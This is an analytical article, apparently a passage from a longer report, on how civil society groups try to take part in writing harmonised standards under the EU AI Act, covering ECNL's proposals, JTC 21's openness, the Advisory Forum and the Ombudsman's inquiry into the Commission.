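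Eva Ignatuschtschenko, a British government official at the session, thought most technical standards had no human rights implications, so civil society could concentrate on the few that did and work through common representatives. That is harder with the AI Act, where ECNL thinks all ten subjects for which standards were requested affect human rights. Andrew Campling, a policy consultant at the session, said technology companies often helped fund the few civil society groups active in internet standards. Counting the groups that take part would not reveal the influence companies may have through such funding.

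The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, rejects the premise behind many of these complaints. It argues that standards are not laws and that existing principles of openness are the right safeguard. The first claim is true of an ISO standard that companies are free to ignore, but not of a harmonised standard under the AI Act, because the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

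The second claim depends on what openness means. A researcher at the IGF session who studies internet standards bodies said that many of them were very open, but "open doesn't mean accessible", because only people with the knowledge, time and energy could follow the work. JTC 21 is less open than those bodies, and the public cannot see its minutes or list of participants. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about this secrecy, the European Commission gave reasons for the restrictions and said that transparency was a key principle of standardisation.

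## Proposals to open the process and what has come of them

ECNL's 2024 plan works within the existing standards process. Iwańska and colleagues accept that few civil society organisations can take part directly, and want those few to represent the aims of the rest in the committee. They announce five priorities but number only four, as 1, 2, 4 and 5. The table starts with coordination, which ECNL wanted first, and then lists these four.

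| Route | Who acts | Timing in the plan | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination | Organisations interested in standards | 2024 | Agreed aims for particular standards |
| Priority 1: JTC 21's workstream on fundamental rights | Any organisation, through ETUC | 2024, urgently | Written comments |
| Priority 2: single standards | Groups with technical expertise or good national contacts | Throughout the drafting | Close monitoring and contacts in the working groups |
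| Priority 4: review of finished standards | Human rights groups with AI and auditing experts | Late 2025 to mid-2026 | Access to the text and to the Commission |
| Priority 5: common specifications | The Commission, under pressure from civil society | 2026 | A finding that the standards fall short on rights |

ECNL had already set up an informal coordination group with Access Now, BEUC, Article 19, Amnesty Tech, the European Disability Forum and a few others. All five named partners, with Amnesty under its main name, signed a joint letter that ECNL organised in April 2026. The alliance has clearly lasted, but the letter was about the Advisory Forum and doesn't show whether the group ever agreed on what a standard should contain, for example one on bias.

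### Comments on drafts

ECNL considered the workstream on fundamental rights the most feasible way for civil society to take part. The workstream, part of JTC 21's Working Group 4, was to produce a technical report on measures to safeguard rights, including an analysis of gaps in existing standards. ETUC coordinated it and offered to keep outside groups informed, so an organisation could send comments without a seat on the committee.

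The weakness of this route is that a technical report sets no requirements, and a company gains no presumption of conformity by following one. The working groups could read about a gap in their draft and leave it unfixed. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, ETUC, a trade union body, has also contributed actively to the standards themselves, including those on risk management and quality management. The quality management standard became EN 18286, the only harmonised standard that the AI Act has so far.

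Priority 2, commenting on individual standards, requires more people. In 2025 ANEC set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, which met in Brussels on 28 and 29 April for training and talks with the AI Office. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* says that experts who join through a national standards body can also work on international standards. Going through a national body is also the only way to influence a vote. CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries, so nine experts from eight of them can't decide a result, but the eight include Germany, Italy and Spain, which carry more weight because voting takes population into account.

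ANEC also trained civil society groups on 3 October 2025 and planned a fundamental rights checklist for their comments at public enquiry. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened less than four weeks later. A checklist suits a group that has a few days to read a draft, though it can't replace an expert who has followed the draft for two years.

JTC 21 created the Task Group on Inclusiveness in January 2023 on the initiative of SBS and ETUC. ETUC chairs it, ANEC recently became a co-chair, and Commission officials and a few industry representatives attend its monthly meetings. By February 2026 it had helped publish ten issues of a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. ECNL had said in 2024 that a task group and a newsletter were not enough for meaningful inclusion.

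The group has since surveyed the committee's diversity and proposed several measures to improve it. According to the European Commission, the proposals are on CEN-CENELEC's online platform, which requires a login, so organisations that have not managed to join cannot read them.

### Review of finished standards

ECNL's fourth priority was to check each finished standard against fundamental rights and to press the Commission to let civil society do so before the Commission approved it. There was little time for such a check on EN 18286, because the Commission published the standard's reference about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it.

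The Commission's account of how it assesses standards gives outside groups no role. ECNL hoped that the Court's ruling on public access would give reviewers the text for free, but the Commission reads the ruling as granting free access only after it has made its decision. A group that finds a serious fault afterwards can still ask a member state or the European Parliament to object. This remedy is slow and depends on persuading a government or the Parliament to take up a technical document.

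### Common specifications

ECNL wanted civil society to ask for common specifications if the standards neglected rights. It thought this route could be more accessible because the Commission writes the specifications. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission adopt them on several grounds, including that standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable harmonised standard has been published or is expected within a reasonable time, and it must consult the Advisory Forum while drafting.

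CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines by the time the Ombudsman asked about common specifications, and that delay alone might have been sufficient grounds for the European Commission to adopt them. The Commission nevertheless replied in February 2026 that it was not planning any "at this stage". It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

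That order of events is risky. If the Commission rejected the standard on data bias in the summer of 2027, it would have less than six months to write a replacement before the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment apply on 2 December. Guidance would be quicker, but it gives companies no presumption of conformity, so they would have less reason to follow it.

### Requests to funders

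Much of the plan depends on money from philanthropic foundations. Iwańska and colleagues describe EU funding as limited and burdensome, and corporate funding as a conflict of interest. They ask foundations to pay for coordination, including among groups working on standards, and to support any organisation that wins a seat on the Advisory Forum. They also suggest "emergency" grants outside the usual funding rounds, because a consultation can open and close before a normal application is approved.

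The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, commissioned the plan and has acted on some of it. Its *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* announces grants for work on implementing the Act, and the fund also paid for ANEC's task force. A one-year grant is useful for training people but poorly suited to work on standards that take two to five years to write.

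ECNL's most practical request is for a network of public interest technologists whom funders would match with civil society groups for well-defined tasks, so that small organisations don't have to compete for the same few experts. Drafts are covered by confidentiality rules, however, so an organisation would have to get the technologist appointed to the committee before they could help with one. Matching would work better at public enquiry, when anyone may comment, and for reviewing finished standards.

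### What meaningful engagement would require

ECNL has also tried to define good participation. In 2023 it published the *Framework for Meaningful Engagement* with SocietyInside, a British organisation that works on trust in technology. The framework is for organisations that assess the human rights effects of AI and need to involve the people affected. Its three elements are a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and a visible impact.

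The framework was not designed for standards committees, so applying it to them is an extrapolation. A shared purpose would require JTC 21 to tell participants early which choices are still open. On the welfare fraud score, for instance, people who receive benefits could usefully discuss which errors a company must measure, but only if the working group had not already settled the question.

In a trustworthy process, participants would at least know who else is taking part and whom they work for. JTC 21 would fail this test because its platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. It would also fail on resources if it expected an unpaid benefits adviser to work the same hours as a company's standards team.

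The committee does better on visible impact. The editor of EN 18286 proposed an answer to every enquiry comment, which is more than many public consultations offer. To meet the test fully, JTC 21 would have to publish those answers so that a group could see whether its comment changed the text and, if not, why.

### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act gave civil society a place on a new Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, the body that represents the member states. ECNL calls the forum the only formal body under the Act with a mandated role for civil society.

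The Forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later the Commission had still not announced the members. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* reproduces a letter that ECNL coordinated and that 30 organisations and five individuals signed. They argued that without the Forum, discussions took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, and that contributing required contacts in Brussels that many groups lack. They also needed dates so that they could raise money and free up staff.

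The Forum first met on 19 June 2026. ECNL complains in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that the delay kept structured advice out of the guidelines on high-risk systems and the AI Omnibus. Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to consult the Forum when it prepares a standardisation request, but the Commission issued its revised request in June 2025, a year before the Forum existed.

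ECNL also criticises the Forum's balance. Of the 174 members, 36 (21%) represent organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest, although the Act requires balanced representation. That fraction may overstate civil society's share, because trade associations are often non-profits too. But some academics on the Forum who are not counted in the 36 may share ECNL's concerns. The number of seats would matter most if the Forum decided by simple majority, and less if it reported minority views.

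On behalf of human rights groups and researchers, ECNL sent the Commission recommendations for the AI Act Advisory Forum's rules of procedure. The forum's members adopted the rules on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. They also elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial members. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group that had signed the April letter. ECNL also has a seat, held by Karolina Iwańska rather than Wisniak.

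It is uncertain whether the Forum will do much about standards. The AI Office offered members a choice of two topics to discuss in November, AI companions and AI agents, and the Commission's account of the meeting does not mention standards. In 2024, ECNL warned against relying on such mixed bodies, where industry can outnumber civil society, and wanted regular meetings between the Commission and civil society alone.

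### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In the same plan, ECNL suggested that groups might complain to the European Ombudsman if the Commission failed to reach out to them properly. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the standards process on 16 July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK).

The organisation argued that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, the Commission must make sure the drafting is open and balanced. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The public would learn who each expert works for, consultants would have to name their clients, and anyone could read the minutes and working documents. It also wanted a better balance of interests on the committee.

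The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and requested documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law.

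The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It said that the quotation was incomplete, and accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail and check the result. It conceded much less on openness. It had refused a request for minutes and affiliations in August 2025 because it did not hold such documents, and it noted that Corporate Europe Observatory never asked for a review of that refusal. Yet it also disclosed that five AI Office officials can open JTC 21's folders on the CEN-CENELEC platform, so in effect the Commission can consult the committee's papers there without treating them as its own.

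The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that this would exclude companies that develop AI, whose expertise the committee needs. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them, since an engineer can say who employs her and keep her seat. The Commission added that someone would have to assess how disclosure affected CEN-CENELEC's business model. That concern makes sense for draft standards, which resemble the product that standards bodies sell, but disclosing a list of employers seems unlikely to reduce their sales.

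In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), dated 30 April, Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying its role but wrote that important issues remained. The Court had ruled on access to finished standards, but not on access to minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations.

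Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. But Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under a headline about transparency.

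Corporate Europe Observatory therefore lost on accountability and balance and won some support on openness. That support has limited force because the Ombudsman cannot give the Commission orders and has no authority over private standards bodies. The Commission does have some leverage over CEN and CENELEC. It partly funds them and, through its request, already requires them to report every six months on how they have helped stakeholders take part. It could ask for a public breakdown of experts by type of employer in the same way, though they could resist. The inquiry has also made useful information public, including the criteria for assessing standards and the Commission's position on common specifications.

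### The proposed standardisation regulation

A change in the law could go further than suggestions. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report by Europe's construction equipment industry, shows that in April the Commission expected to propose a revised standardisation regulation in the third quarter, as part of the European Product Act package. The proposal came in October.

ANEC and BEUC called for a "standardisation governance act" in 2024, and ANEC wants a better balance between industry's experts and the few from civil society. The reforms that EUbusiness reported focus instead on speed and on representation for smaller companies. Small firms and consumer groups share some problems, such as fees and lack of staff, so cheaper or simpler participation could help both. But a small company that sells recruitment software has an interest in a lenient test for bias. Small firms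 are also relatively well placed already, since SBS chairs the working group responsible for risk management.

The Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the proposal. The AI Act took three years to pass. Even if this regulation takes half as long, it will pass after the first deadline for high-risk systems, too late to affect how JTC 21 writes most of the current standards.

### Speed, votes and money

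All these proposals could slow down standards that are already late. Each new participant can raise comments that the committee must resolve, and a committee that works by consensus can't simply outvote a persistent objector. But nothing in the record of JTC 21 suggests that civil society caused the existing delays. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical experts, and the committee missed its deadlines with few civil society members on it.

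Wider participation is most likely to cause delay if it comes late. A consumer expert's objection in the first months takes a discussion to address, but the same objection after the enquiry can require another round of drafting. The Commission might have accepted the lift standard it turned down if the committee had listened to consumer representatives. The small drafting groups of October 2025 made late participation more likely.

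The opposite objection is that the proposals change too little. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next* warns that a seat without a vote may amount to "mere participation" rather than genuine engagement. The warning is right about formal power, but the vote comes at the end, on a text that others have spent years writing. A group with a vote and no staff could vote against a bad standard but would have little chance of improving it.

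Civil society has had influence elsewhere without having a vote. Iwańska and colleagues report that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, some of civil society's recommendations appeared in the Commission's investigations and draft rules. Groups had coordinated well, and the Commission wanted their expertise. ECNL doubts that this influence will carry over fully to the AI Act, where civil society and the Commission disagree more, especially on policing and migration. Influence is even harder to gain at JTC 21, because civil society also has to persuade companies that will have to follow the standard.

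Funding would probably help civil society groups more than a vote would, at least while drafts are still open. It pays for experts' time to read the text, propose wording and come back to defend it. ANEC's nine experts are a start, but JTC 21 is preparing nine documents for the Commission, which leaves one expert for each.
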